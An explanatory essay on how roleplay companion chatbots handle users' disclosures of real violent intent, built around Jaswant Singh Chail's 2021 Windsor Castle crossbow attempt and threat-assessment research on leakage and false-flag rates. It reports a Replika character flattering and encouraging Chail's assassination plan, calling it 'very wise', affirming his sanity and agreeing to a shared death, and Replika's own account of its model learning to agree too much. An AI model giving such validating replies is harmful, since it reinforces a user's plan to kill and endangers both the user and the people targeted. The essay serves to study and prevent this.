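# When a roleplay companion should break character after a user reveals violent intent

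## Companion characters and the Windsor Castle case

A roleplay companion is a chatbot that plays a character, such as a friend, lover or villain, in a continuing relationship or story with the user. Two widely used services are Replika, which opened to the public in 2017, and Character.AI. Replika has had more than 30 million sign-ups, according to *Replika is building your next friend*, a Pioneers of AI interview with its founder, Eugenia Kuyda. Much of what people write to these characters is affectionate, confiding or clearly fictional. A few users, however, have made a disclosure, meaning a statement inside or outside the story that they really intend to hurt someone. The model behind the character then has to respond to the disclosure, even though the product is designed to play along.

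In one such case, on Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent most of that month talking about his plan to a Replika character. The public record of the case is unusually full and includes the findings a judge published after hearing six days of psychiatric evidence.

### How a companion app works

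The app is built around a large language model, a program that learns from a great deal of text. Hwb, the Welsh government's website for schools, explains that such a model writes sentences by predicting words. Each reply is therefore a guess at what fits the conversation so far. Replika says in an undated post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*, that it trained its own model on more than 100 million dialogues and later added users' votes on individual replies to the training data.

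On many services, the model receives a character card, a written description of the character it plays, along with the conversation. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Character.AI users can write one by giving a name, a personality and guidelines for behaviour. They can also pick a character that somebody else has written. Replika asks new users some questions and lets them make an avatar and a backstory.

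A language model on its own keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the app stores earlier chats, or notes on them, and feeds some of that back in. The amount matters for disclosures because a model that receives only the latest few messages cannot connect today's talk of a journey with a threat from two weeks ago. Memory also makes the relationship feel continuous. *You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025), an essay on chatbots and radicalisation, describes this as a difference from the films and novels that earlier attackers fixated on. A film is the same for everyone who watches it, whereas a chatbot's replies change with the user and can keep changing for months.

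Companion apps run filters outside the model. Replika's post describes classifiers that label every message, whether from the user or the companion, as safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. When the label is self-harm, the app picks a reply that staff wrote in advance instead of generating one. A threat to kill another person has no category of its own and would presumably be labeled "unsafe". Newer products may add a guardrail model, a separate model that reads the conversation and can flag, block or replace a reply.

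In the same post, Replika acknowledges that its model can learn to agree too much, because the company builds it to align with the person using it and people tend to vote for replies that agree with them. The model also takes messages at face value. Replika tried to correct this with several hundred sample answers, some of which taught the model not to condone violence, and found that they worked reasonably well in short contexts. This training probably came too late for Chail's conversations, since the post mentions ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, and dates the training to the year before the post.

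*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of Replika he used. It reports a survey of users in late 2021, when the app mixed generated text with scripted conversations. Keywords about depression, suicidal thoughts or abuse prompted the app to direct users immediately to human help, such as a crisis line. The paper does not list violence towards others among these topics.

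Finally, the company may or may not read these conversations. Mozilla's *Replika*, a privacy review, warned that the app records everything users share in conversation, including photos, video, voice and text. Storing a message doesn't mean that a person reads it. Some companies do review messages and act on them. OpenAI reported a user's threats against his former girlfriend to the FBI, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans To Murder* (2026).

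### Being in character

Roleplay depends on a fictional frame, the shared understanding that what is said belongs to a story and makes no claims about the real world. Within that frame, a character can boast of a murder without anyone confessing to a real one. The model is in character while it speaks as the character, with the character's voice, history and beliefs. It breaks character when it speaks as the AI system about the real world, for example by saying that it is a program and asking whether the user means what they just wrote.

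Users have reasons to dislike such interruptions. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for over a month. About half described it as a friend or companion, and they valued its constant availability and lack of judgement. Thirty students, or 3%, volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These are self-reports from people who had stayed with the app, so they probably overstate its benefits, but they show what some users could lose if the character turns cold or official at the wrong moment.

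Users protested when Kuyda's company restricted sexual content in early 2023. The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda* records their objections, including the complaint that a loved virtual friend was no longer the same. Kuyda recalled that removing a choice of profile pictures, an earlier and much smaller change, had caused nearly as much anger.

Dark material is also common in these chats. Zhang and colleagues collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 Character.AI users and found risky or dark roleplay, meaning illicit or taboo scenarios, in 30.7% of the sessions. Emotional support appeared in 80.3%. The categories overlap, so a single session can include both real confidences and fictional crimes. A model that broke character at every mention of killing would interrupt many users who were only writing fiction.

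Users can think of a companion as both software and human-like. Maples and colleagues found that 62% of the students they surveyed thought of Replika as software, 90% thought of it as human-like, and only 14% held a single belief about what it was. Chail's state of mind was an extreme version of this, and psychiatrists spent days in court disagreeing about it.

### What Chail told Sarai

The main record of the case is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), in which the judge set out the chronology before passing sentence at the Central Criminal Court in London. Press reports of the hearings give the exact wording of many of the chatbot's replies.

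Chail's plan predated the chatbot. He had visited Amritsar with his family in 2018 and said the 1919 massacre there had angered him. He told a psychiatrist that he decided in early 2021 to avenge it by killing the Queen. He applied unsuccessfully to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. His thinking also drew on Star Wars and its villains, the Sith. In September he searched online for the royal family's Christmas arrangements, and on 9 November he bought the crossbow.

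He joined Replika on 2 December and created a character called Sarai. Over the following weeks he exchanged 5,280 messages with it, many of them sexual, according to Guernsey Press' *Stars Wars fan who aimed to kill late Queen exchanged sex talk* (2023).

On 5 December, three days into their conversations, he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him and thought him a good person. The prosecutor read the replies aloud in court. The Slough Observer reported that Sarai said it was "impressed" and that he was "different from the others". When he asked whether it still loved him, it replied, "Absolutely I do."

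On 9 December, four days after the first mention of an assassin, the app sent a message from Sarai that raised the subject of roleplay and suggested a romantic one.

On 11 December Chail mentioned a practical preparation. Sarai asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose, and he answered that he would probably die. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. He then talked about the two of them meeting after death, and described himself as a "sad, pathetic, murderous Sikh Sith assassin who wants to die". According to Maples and colleagues, suicidal language should have triggered a referral to a crisis line. Hilliard mentions no such referral, but quotes only extracts from the conversation.

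On 13 December he asked Sarai whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it replied that it did not think so. The next day he described hearing voices in the static of his car radio.

On 17 December Chail told Sarai, "I believe my purpose is to assassinate the Queen of the royal family." The BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen* reproduced the reply from the court's screenshots. Sarai nodded and called this "very wise", and when Chail asked why, told him he was "very well trained". Chail also asked whether he could do it if the Queen was at Windsor, and Sarai answered "We have to find a way", according to the NZ Herald.

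Sarai came close to breaking character once. On 18 December, Chail suggested to Sarai that its love was only programming, and Sarai replied, "I'm an AI…I'm a robot through and through." The reply addressed only what Sarai was and did not mention the Queen. By the next day, Sarai was telling him that their love was real.

On 21 December he filmed himself in a metal mask, announcing that he would try to kill the Queen. On 22 December he asked Sarai whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai told him that this would be all right. He booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day and travelled on the 23rd. On Christmas Eve he told Sarai that he would die the next day. Sarai replied that it would never let that happen, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

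Shortly after 8:10 on Christmas morning, a police protection officer saw Chail walking through the private grounds. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He dropped the crossbow when the officer told him to.

### Why he stopped

Most retellings say that the chatbot encouraged Chail's assassination plan but leave out his explanation for approaching the protection officer. In February 2022 he told police that he had changed his mind. While hiding in what he considered a perfect position, he had remembered Sarai telling him earlier in the month that his purpose was to live, and had realised that his purpose was not to kill anyone. When the officers suggested that he had simply seen the plan failing, he denied it.

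Hilliard accepted this. In his findings he writes that Chail remembered what Sarai had said about his purpose "and so he abandoned his plan".

Chail's account is limited evidence because he gave it two months after the event, from a secure hospital, and never testified, so the prosecution could not cross-examine him on it. Hilliard, who had heard the whole case, wrote that he had treated all of Chail's statements with caution, but he still believed him. The chats also make it hard to dismiss the point as a defence lawyer's invention.

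On this account, a line that Sarai delivered in character stopped him. It worked somewhat like in-character dissuasion, in which the character argues against violence in its own voice without leaving the story. But the resemblance is partly luck, because the line answered a remark about Chail's own death and contained no objection to killing the Queen. Six days later, Sarai called the killing wise. Chail had received both messages by the time he entered the castle grounds, and at the last moment he happened to act on the earlier one.

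### The psychiatric dispute

Three forensic psychiatrists gave evidence. Dr Christian Brown and Dr Jonathan Hafferty had each been in charge of Chail's care at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. Professor Nigel Blackwood, whom the prosecution instructed, had interviewed Chail for about four hours and read the records.

Brown diagnosed a first episode of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, together with mild to moderate depression. Guernsey Press' *Windsor Castle crossbow 'assassin' admitted having 'harsh purpose'* (2023) reports that he relied on Chail's sense of mission, his identity as a Sith and his relationship with Sarai. Chail had known "angels" since childhood, three male and one female, and came to believe that the chatbot was a way of reaching the female one. On this view, he could know that Replika was an app and still be deluded about what he was reaching through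 it.

Hafferty agreed that Chail was psychotic. Chail had questioned Sarai's love and the chatbot had replied that it was a robot, an exchange that could suggest he was checking his beliefs against reality. Hafferty argued that Chail didn't accept the reply, since he still expected to join Sarai after death.

Blackwood saw no psychosis. He thought Chail was a lonely, naive and angry 19-year-old looking for purpose and notoriety. In his opinion, the angels were pseudo-hallucinations, which Chail recognised as unreal and could control. Blackwood wrote in his report that Chail could still tell he was dealing with an AI, but in court he was "neutral" on whether Chail had realised this about Sarai. The prosecutor, Alison Morgan KC, made the same case against Brown. She argued that Chail knew how he looked to others, because he had called himself a "delusional mad bastard" in his journal.

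Hilliard sided mainly with the treating doctors. He found that Chail was psychotic by 25 December and that his belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot was a delusion. But the psychosis had begun in September at the earliest, after Chail had already thought of killing the Queen. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in hospital, and a further five on licence.

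The experts were much closer in their views on the chatbot's influence. Brown thought that Chail's loneliness and suicidal state had left him particularly vulnerable to Sarai's apparent encouragement. Blackwood, who rejected the diagnosis, also thought that the supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Hafferty told the court that some of the "semi-random answers" had arguably "pushed him in that direction", and that the program was not sophisticated enough to detect the risk of suicide or homicide. *How AI could transform the future of crime*, a Sky News report reposted by Newsio, includes this testimony.

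"Reinforced" seems the right word. By the time Sarai was created, the plan was some ten months old and Chail had had the crossbow for weeks, and Hilliard made no finding that the replies caused the attempt. The doctors' agreement also matters because, if the encouragement was harmful whether or not Chail was psychotic, a model in Sarai's position did not need a diagnosis to rule out "very wise" as a reply.

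### What the case leaves open

One of the three questions the case raises is when the model could have identified a real threat. Thousands of people might type "I'm an assassin", as Chail did on 5 December, for fun, and his borrowings from Star Wars made it look more like a game. By 11 December the chat included a practical preparation and an expectation of dying. It included a real, living target by 17 December and a question about timing on 22 December. The model had no access to the crossbow order or the job applications. But it had information that no human had, because Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. Threat assessors call it leakage when someone tells a third party of an intent to harm a target, and they treat it as a serious warning.

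Another question is what the model should have said. Sarai agreed with Chail, reassured him that he was sane and promised him a shared afterlife. Clinicians would call this collusion, which means acting or speaking as if a person's delusion were true. Yet the bare statement that Sarai was a robot had no observable effect, while a few affectionate words in character may have saved lives, including Chail's. So it is not obvious that the model should simply have dropped the character, or how it should have spoken once it had.

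The last question is who should have been told. Chail tried to email his journal to his sister in the early hours of 25 December, but it never reached her. He sent his video to her and about thirty others at 08:06, when he was already inside the private grounds. By then, the Queen's name had been in his Replika chat for eight days. Nothing in Hilliard's account suggests that anyone at the company had read it, and Replika had not answered the BBC's questions when the BBC reported his sentence. An alert on 17 December would have left time to find him. But someone would have had to decide which of the many dark conversations on such a service a person should read, and users confide in these characters partly because they believe nobody is reading.

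## Leakage: telling a third party about a planned attack

Professional threat assessors make this kind of decision by judging, from what a person says and does, whether they are moving towards an attack on a particular target. The field grew out of US Secret Service work after attacks on public figures, and leakage is one of its main concepts.

### What counts as leakage

Mary Ellen O'Toole of the FBI introduced the term "leakage" in a 2000 study of school violence. She used it for almost any clue to violent thoughts, fantasies or intentions, including clues in stories, songs and doodles. She and the forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy later narrowed it, in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment* (2011), to "communication to a third party of an intent to do harm to a target".

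A threat sent to the victim or the police is a direct threat rather than leakage. The difference matters because people who attack public figures rarely warn them. Meloy and O'Toole cite two studies, one American and one European, in which none of the combined 58 attackers and assassins had sent a direct threat to the target or to law enforcement. Yet 63% of the 83 people in the American study had made threats of some kind about the target, usually to relatives, friends or colleagues. Direct threats deserve more weight between people who know each other well, because they predict violence better the closer the relationship is.

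The definition excludes violent fantasies, because the speaker states no intent, and figures of speech such as "I'll kill him", because the speaker doesn't mean them. But it is often unclear from the wording alone whether the speaker intends violence. Five months before Charles Whitman shot people from a tower at the University of Texas in 1966, he told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about doing so. The psychiatrist did not act, and later said that other students often made similar remarks. Matti Saari, who killed ten people at a Finnish college in 2008, had told his half-sister that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting. She thought he was joking. Meloy and O'Toole treat both remarks as leakage. They advise assessors to consider any such remark together with the person's other behaviour, because a judgement based on one remark alone will probably be wrong.

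A claim to have been joking is weak evidence of whether someone will attack. The man who carried out the 2009 shootings in Binghamton, New York, had told a coworker that he would like to shoot the President. The coworker planned to inform the FBI but decided not to when the man said it was a joke (Lankford, Adkins and Madfis, *Are the Deadliest Mass Shootings Preventable?*, 2019). In August 2026, Anthropic alerted San Francisco police to a user whose conversations with its chatbot allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. He too said he had been joking, and police neither charged nor detained him (Dominican Republic Post, *The chatbot murder guide*, 2026).

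### The eight warning behaviours

Meloy and several colleagues placed leakage in a list of eight warning behaviours, which are changes in conduct that can precede an attack:

- Pathway: researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack.
- Fixation: a growing and pathological preoccupation with a person or a cause, usually while the person's work or social life declines.
- Identification: a wish to be a warrior, an attachment to weapons or earlier attackers, or a belief that one is the agent of a cause.
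- Novel aggression: a first act of violence, apparently unrelated to the planned attack, that tests whether the person can go through with it.
- Energy burst: more frequent or more varied activity related to the target, usually in the last weeks, days or hours.
- Leakage: as defined above.
- Last resort: signs that the person sees no choice but violence and feels that it has to happen now.
- Directly communicated threat: a threat to the target or to law enforcement before the attack.

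Several of these warning behaviours can appear in one conversation. Chail's messages to Sarai, for example, combined leakage with identification (he called himself a Sith assassin) and pathway behaviour (he mentioned his preparation).

*The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) reports that four of the eight warning behaviors separated attackers from non-attackers in multiple studies, with medium to large effects: pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort. Leakage is not among them, which may be partly because of how people come to the attention of assessors. Someone who never attacks often has a file only because he said something alarming, so leakage would be common in both groups. If so, leakage is a good reason to start assessing someone but a poor basis for concluding that he will attack.

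Leakage can also come late, as it did in the Pittsburgh case that Amman and colleagues analyse. Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at a synagogue in 2018, posted hundreds of messages on the social network Gab, many of them antisemitic. Only the last one stated an intent to attack, and he posted it about a minute before he went in. He had posted less during the final week and nothing at all the day before. Amman and colleagues note that online activity often falls during an energy burst, as the person turns to offline preparations. A companion app that flags only what users write would miss that silence, though it might be the most worrying thing a user does after a disclosure.

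### How often attackers leak

*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, counting only shootings in public places in which at least four victims died. Coders worked from public material such as diaries, court transcripts, police records and press coverage, and at least three of them checked each case independently.

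Of the 170 shooters, 79 (46.5%) had told a third party that they intended to do harm. Only 35 of them mentioned a shooting, while the other 44 spoke of violence in general. Most (52) told someone in person, and ten did so online. Fifteen told a coworker or boss, 14 a wife or girlfriend, eight a friend or neighbour, seven a classmate, six a member of their immediate family and five a bartender or waitress. Only three told a mental health professional and two the police, so most of the people who heard had no training in how to respond.

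Other studies have produced higher figures. Peterson and colleagues and Lankford and colleagues cite most of those below.

| Group studied | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 170 US mass shooters, 1966–2019 | Telling a third party of an intent to harm | 46.5% |
| US active shooters, 2000–2013 (FBI) | Expressing violent thoughts or intent | 56% |
| 115 public mass shooters, 1990–2014 | Any leakage | 58% |
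| 34 adolescent mass murderers | Threatening statements | 58% |
| 30 adult mass murderers | Specific or general threats | 67% |
| 37 school shootings (US Secret Service) | At least one other person knew beforehand | 81% |
| 15 deadliest US mass shootings, 1998–2018 | Telling others of violent thoughts or intent | 87% |

Differences in definition explain part of the spread. Lankford and colleagues included violent thoughts as well as intent, and they counted as leakage the Columbine and Virginia Tech attackers' creative writing about fictional mass shootings. The 2011 definition would exclude a story that doesn't reveal an intent to attack. Under the wider definition, a great many ordinary dark stories on a roleplay service would count as leakage.

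Leakage also varies with age. In Peterson and colleagues' data, 18 of the 21 shooters aged 20 or under leaked, compared with 61 of the 149 older ones. Of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools, 12 leaked. A sample of school attacks will therefore produce a higher leakage rate than a sample of workplace attacks.

The depth of the investigation probably also affects how much leakage is found. After removing overlapping cases, Lankford and colleagues found leakage in 87% of the 15 deadliest attacks and 52% of the FBI's other active shooter cases. People who plan larger attacks may talk more, but the deadliest attacks also attract official inquiries and years of journalism, which turn up remarks that might be missed after a smaller attack. The sample of deadliest attacks is too small to separate these explanations.

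### Cry for help or bid for fame

Peterson and colleagues tested two explanations of why people leak their plans. The "cry for help" explanation is that a suicidal or desperate person tells somebody because part of them wants help. The "fame seeking" explanation is that the person wants an audience, and leaking is an early way to get one. The first would favour crisis care, and the second might justify a more punitive response.

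Peterson and colleagues used odds ratios to compare leakage among shooters with and without a history of counselling. Among the 49 with such a history, 36 leaked and 13 did not, so the odds of leaking were 36 divided by 13, or about 2.8. Among the other 121, 43 leaked and 78 did not, so the odds were about 0.55. The odds ratio, the first figure divided by the second, was about 5. After adjustment for age, location, suicidality and other factors, it rose to 7.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 24.8.

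Shooters who had been suicidal before the attack also had higher odds of leaking (3.7, interval 1.0 to 13.6). Those whose psychosis played a part in the crime had lower odds (0.3, interval 0.1 to 0.8). None of the fame-seeking factors, such as a manifesto or an interest in earlier mass shootings, predicted leakage once the model included the controls. Peterson and colleagues concluded that leakage looks more like a cry for help than an attempt to gain fame.

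The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The intervals are wide, and only 12 of the 170 shooters had a fame-seeking motive, so the study could easily have missed an effect. Peterson and colleagues also counted missing information as "no". Poorly documented shooters would therefore tend to be recorded as having neither had counselling nor leaked, and well-documented ones as having done both, which alone could create some of the association.

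Meloy and O'Toole propose different motives: excitement, a sense of power, a wish to frighten, attention seeking and anxiety about the coming act. They write that a desire to be stopped is generally not the reason. Their view is based on case work, so it does not refute the statistics. A person may want relief from an unbearable state without wanting anyone to prevent the attack.

The link with suicidality is useful for a companion app whichever reading is right. Somebody who talks about wanting to die may also be talking about killing, and an automatic reply that deals only with self-harm could leave the talk of killing unanswered. In this sample, people whose psychosis contributed to the attack tended to tell others less, so silence towards family and doctors is weak evidence that someone is not planning an attack. Chail, whom the judge found to be psychotic, hid his plan from nearly everyone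 but told a chatbot. The shootings in the database ended in 2019, too early to show whether other people also tell chatbots what they hide from those around them.

### Killings of partners

Mass shootings are rare, and a user who tells a roleplay companion about violent intent may well be talking about a current or former partner. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* (Rumpf, Horn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 publications on killings of intimate partners. In the 39 that reported announcements of the killing, between 16% and 97% of perpetrators had made one, from one day to two years beforehand.

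That range is too wide to be a useful estimate. Rumpf and colleagues use the broader word "leaking", which covers threats, suicidal behaviour, planning and earlier attempts to kill. None of the 47 publications used the term, so they had to match other people's categories to their own. The category of announcements includes threats with a weapon, and the studies did not separate threats made to the victim from statements to a third party. Two other studies looked at leakage in the narrower sense and found it before 37% of homicides in close relationships.

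Threats to a partner can also be a means of control, and most people who make them never kill. Rumpf and colleagues stress that announcements are far more common than killings, and that well under 1% of cases of partner violence end in death. They found no research on partner homicide that compared people who announced a killing and carried it out with people who announced one but did not.

### From leakage to the risk of an attack

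Most of these figures come from studies that start with attackers and look back to see what share had leaked. A company that runs a chatbot needs to know the reverse, the share of people who say such things and then attack. Meloy and O'Toole acknowledged in 2011 that the research had no comparison groups, and asked for studies of leakage that was not followed by an attack. Fifteen years later, Amman and colleagues still report that the field lacks prospective studies, which would follow people forward from the warning.

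A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two shares can be. Suppose a companion app has a million users, 50 of them are planning violence, and 25 of those 50 tell their character about it. A detector catches 90% of the people who disclose and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- True flags: 0.9 × 25 = 22.5
- False flags: 0.001 × 999,975 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are true: 22.5 ÷ 1,022.5 ≈ 2.2%

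About one in 45 flagged users is planning violence. The detector also misses more than half of the 50 users who are planning violence, mostly because 25 of them never mentioned it.

A detector that caught all 25 disclosures would raise the share of true flags only from 2.2% to 2.4%, while cutting the false flags to 0.01% of users would raise it to about 18%. A second check, either by a human reviewer or through a well-chosen question to the user, can also remove false flags. If it cleared 95% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones, about 20 true and 50 false flags would remain.

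The example assumes that the detector flags only one innocent user in a thousand, which would be hard to achieve given how common Zhang and colleagues found dark roleplay to be. According to Dominican Republic Post, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably tell hypothetical talk from talk that is likely to lead to harm, and that a low threshold would catch novelists.

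The 0.1% is also a rate per user, but a real filter may check every message. If each message had a 0.1% chance of a false flag and the errors were independent, about 9.5% of users who sent 100 harmless messages would be flagged at least once, or about 95,000 in a million. Real errors would cluster on the same people and stories, so fewer users would be flagged, but still far more than 1,000.

For the rarest kinds of attack, the ratio of false flags to correct ones is worse. Lankford and colleagues estimate that for each American who will commit a public mass shooting, more than a million never will. Among a million users, the detector would therefore produce about 1,000 false flags and, on average, catch fewer than one future mass shooter.

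The flags are still useful. In the example, a randomly chosen user has a 25 in a million chance of having disclosed a real plan, while a flagged user's chance is nearly 900 times higher, at about 2 per cent. That is easily enough to justify a question or a few minutes of a trained reader's time, but it is much weaker support for sending police to 45 homes to find one person with a plan.

### Transient and substantive threats

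Schools face the same problem on a smaller scale, because pupils make many threats and carry out very few. Many American schools use guidelines by the psychologist Dewey Cornell, under which staff classify threats as transient or substantive. A transient threat is a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger that passes once the pupil has explained or apologised. A substantive threat expresses an intent that lasts beyond the moment, and staff look for signs such as a detailed plan, a weapon, an accomplice or repetition over time.

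Peterson and colleagues object that this approach may be too narrow. More than half of the shooters who leaked spoke only of violence in general, so assessors who focus on specific threats could dismiss them. The objection seems fair when a scheme looks for detail, but less so when it looks for persistence. A user who tells a companion every night for a month that people are going to pay has named no target or date, but the intent has clearly persisted.

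A retraction is harder to rely on. A pupil who takes back a threat in front of a teacher has usually calmed down, but the Binghamton attacker also took back his threat. The man who attacked an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had earlier claimed at work to have links to terrorist groups. When the FBI interviewed him about those claims, he said he had lied to scare his coworkers, according to Lankford and colleagues. If a model asks whether the user is serious and the user says "no", that answer is some evidence, but the model should not disregard everything the user said earlier.

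There is some evidence that what people leak can distinguish those who act from those who don't. Rumpf and colleagues cite two recent tools for assessing the risk of terrorist attacks that identified both groups with satisfactory accuracy. They also report that several kinds of leaking together are a stronger signal than one. The tools assess people who have already attracted concern, so their accuracy would not carry over to all of an app's users.

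### Whether a chatbot is a third party

Read strictly, the 2011 definition of leakage might not cover a message to a chatbot, because Meloy and O'Toole write that third parties are typically other people. But they leave room for means of communication "yet to be invented", and they count the diary in which Sirhan Sirhan repeatedly wrote "RFK must die" before he assassinated Robert F. Kennedy, though he showed it to nobody. They require that a professional could have discovered the statement before the attack. A stored chat log meets that test if somebody at the company can read it.

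A user writes to a companion in private, as in a diary, but receives replies, as from a confidant, that can encourage, question or discourage the plan. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, used the phrase "facilitated fixation" for what she and others now see in cases involving chatbots. She told Mother Jones in April 2026 that vulnerable people use these systems to find validation for how they feel, and can also put together a plan of action that they could not have made alone. The magazine interviewed five threat assessment leaders in the United States and Canada, most of whom spoke anonymously. One described half a dozen recent cases with a chatbot component, most of them involving a risk of violence at work. These accounts are impressions from people who handle such cases, based on confidential files rather than a count.

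Violent language in conversations with AI is often diffuse and names no target (Fortune, 2026), which leaves part of Meloy and O'Toole's definition unmet. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that its criteria for alerting the police are flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a method or a time.

Conventional threat assessment also assumes that somebody hears the leakage and passes it on. Meloy and O'Toole call the untrained witness the weak link, since people explain such remarks away, play them down or assume that someone else will act. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) argues that familiar counterterrorism tools, including threat assessment and reports from human sources, may no longer be enough now that AI can itself be a setting for radicalisation. Strangers can see and report a worrying post on social media,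 but Mother Jones notes that only the AI companies can see most of what users write to chatbots. When a user tells only a companion, there may be no human witness unless the company has arranged for one.

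## Telling a real disclosure from a fictional one

When a user tells only a companion about a violent plan, the model has to work out whether the plan is fictional before anyone can decide how to respond. Sometimes the wording makes this clear. Often, though, a player and a person with a real plan could type the same sentence, and the only difference is how it connects to the user's life.

### The fictional frame

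Whether a statement is part of the fiction depends on who is speaking, which world the words describe, and whether the speaker is asserting anything. A user who plays a knight and types "I will kill the king at dawn" is speaking as the knight about an imaginary kingdom, and isn't asserting anything about the real world.

Users also speak as authors. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22,374 posts from Character.AI's forum on Reddit and describes users as both performers and directors. One user, a lesbian, sometimes plays romances with male characters because "I'm not my character and it's fun!" A user speaking as director can sincerely say "I want him dead by chapter three" and be talking only about the story.

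In a real disclosure, the user speaks as himself about the real world and means what he says, but he may still use the story's language. Someone who has spent weeks of roleplay plotting against "the king" can start using "the king" to mean his landlord and "dawn" to mean tomorrow morning, without any change in tone. He may not be trying to hide anything, since he and the character already use these words.

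A user can also stop treating the roleplay as fiction while the companion continues it. According to Hilliard, Chail wrote in his journal that a voice had confirmed where his target would be, although Sarai had told him something different. He was treating as fact a line that the app had generated to fit the conversation.

### How common violent play is

Violent language is weak evidence of a real disclosure because so much of it is play. In *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 102 adults in Australia chatted for a week with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI. A moderation classifier flagged violence in 1,658 of 17,305 exchanges (9.6%), and two of the researchers checked its flags. Even if the classifier flagged every real disclosure, a flag would raise the odds that an exchange contained one only about tenfold (1 ÷ 0.096).

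The classifier flagged 13.6% of exchanges as violent among the participants with the least depression, loneliness and anxiety, compared with 4.3% to 5.5% in the three more distressed groups. The percentages pool everyone's exchanges, so a few keen players could account for much of that gap. The study also excluded people with serious mental health conditions. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that violent roleplay is a symptom of distress.

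Creators often write violence into their characters. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) read the descriptions creators had written to define 2,468 Character.AI characters. They found violence or abuse in 22% of the most popular characters and 12% of a random sample, and 8% of the popular ones belonged to the mafia or another criminal gang. Characters were violent towards the user more often than the user was violent towards them. These descriptions show what creators wanted rather than what happened in the chats, but a user who picks a mafia boss presumably expects threats.

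Some users want to play the violent character. "Violence play", in which people act out fights or abuse to feel powerful, made up 15% of the motives that Ma and colleagues found in the Reddit posts.

Children do this too. Aura (2026), a company that sells parental monitoring software, worked with the University of North Carolina on a study of what 3,363 young Americans typed into AI apps of all kinds. Violence appeared in 15% of the conversations. The share was 15–24% among children under 12 and 6–8% among 16- and 17-year-olds. Aura's earlier figure for children's companionship chats alone, reported in Axios' *AI companions* (2025), was just over a third.

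These studies use different units, from single exchanges to a day's messages, so their percentages can't be compared directly. None measured how many users meant what they wrote.

### Signs that a statement is about the real world

The signs below are warning behaviours from threat assessment, adapted to chat. It is unclear how well they work on ordinary roleplay, and each has an innocent explanation as well.

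| Sign | Why it points outside the story | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A real named person or place | Few plots need the user's own manager or street | Fan fiction uses celebrities, and novels use real cities |
| A date | A real plan has to fit a calendar | The story has its own calendar, or friends are meeting to play |
| Something bought or practised | It costs money or effort in the real world | The character did it, or the user has a hobby |
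| A grievance from the user's own life | It supplies a real motive | People rework painful events in fiction |
| Farewells | The user expects not to return | The user is leaving the app or ending a story, or is suicidal but has no wish to hurt others |
| A plan that persists across sessions and stories | It has outlived the plot it came from | The user enjoys repeating a plot |

The innocent explanations are common. Kieserman and colleagues found a popular character that casts the user as assistant to a real K-pop singer. They also quote a Reddit user who uses roleplay to replay situations that once triggered mental health episodes, because nobody can get hurt there.

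Returning to the same plot is ordinary among people who write fiction with AI, so it is easy to misread as a sign of real intent. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved making fiction. Some users asked for variations of one story for months, and one of them returned to the same news editor and her time-travelling romance in more than 30 conversations. It is more worrying when the story changes but the plan doesn't, for example when the setting moves from a castle to a spaceship and the same man is still going to suffer on the same day.

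Counting the signs that a disclosure is real can mislead, because several signs may have the same innocent explanation. A thriller can mention a real city and a real date simply because the story is set there and then. A real name, a recent purchase and a farewell would need three separate innocent explanations, so together they are much stronger evidence of a real disclosure.

### Identification and ordinary roleplay

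Identification, in which a person takes on the identity of a warrior or attacker, is the hardest warning behaviour to recognise on a companion app, because users go there to play somebody else. The main test is whether the user stays in the role outside the story. Someone who is only playing drops it to complain about the app or talk about dinner, while someone who identifies with the role keeps it when talking about work, family and their own body, and may come to see their everyday self as a disguise.

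Chail had gone that far by Christmas. In his video he said, "My name was Jaswant Singh Chail. My name is Darth Chailus." He wrote in his journal that his metal mask was his true face and that shaving his head was one of the last stages of becoming Darth Chailus, and he asked to be buried in the mask. Hilliard found good evidence that Chail thought he was turning into a Sith Lord, or that one was emerging from him.

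But Chail also knew that the Sith came from films. His journal describes them as part of a popular science fiction franchise, and Blackwood thought that his calling one Sith a "fictional villain" was consistent with being able to tell fantasy from reality. If a model had asked whether he knew Star Wars was invented, his answer would have been reassuring but useless. A more useful question would have been whether being a Sith meant he had to do anything outside the chat.

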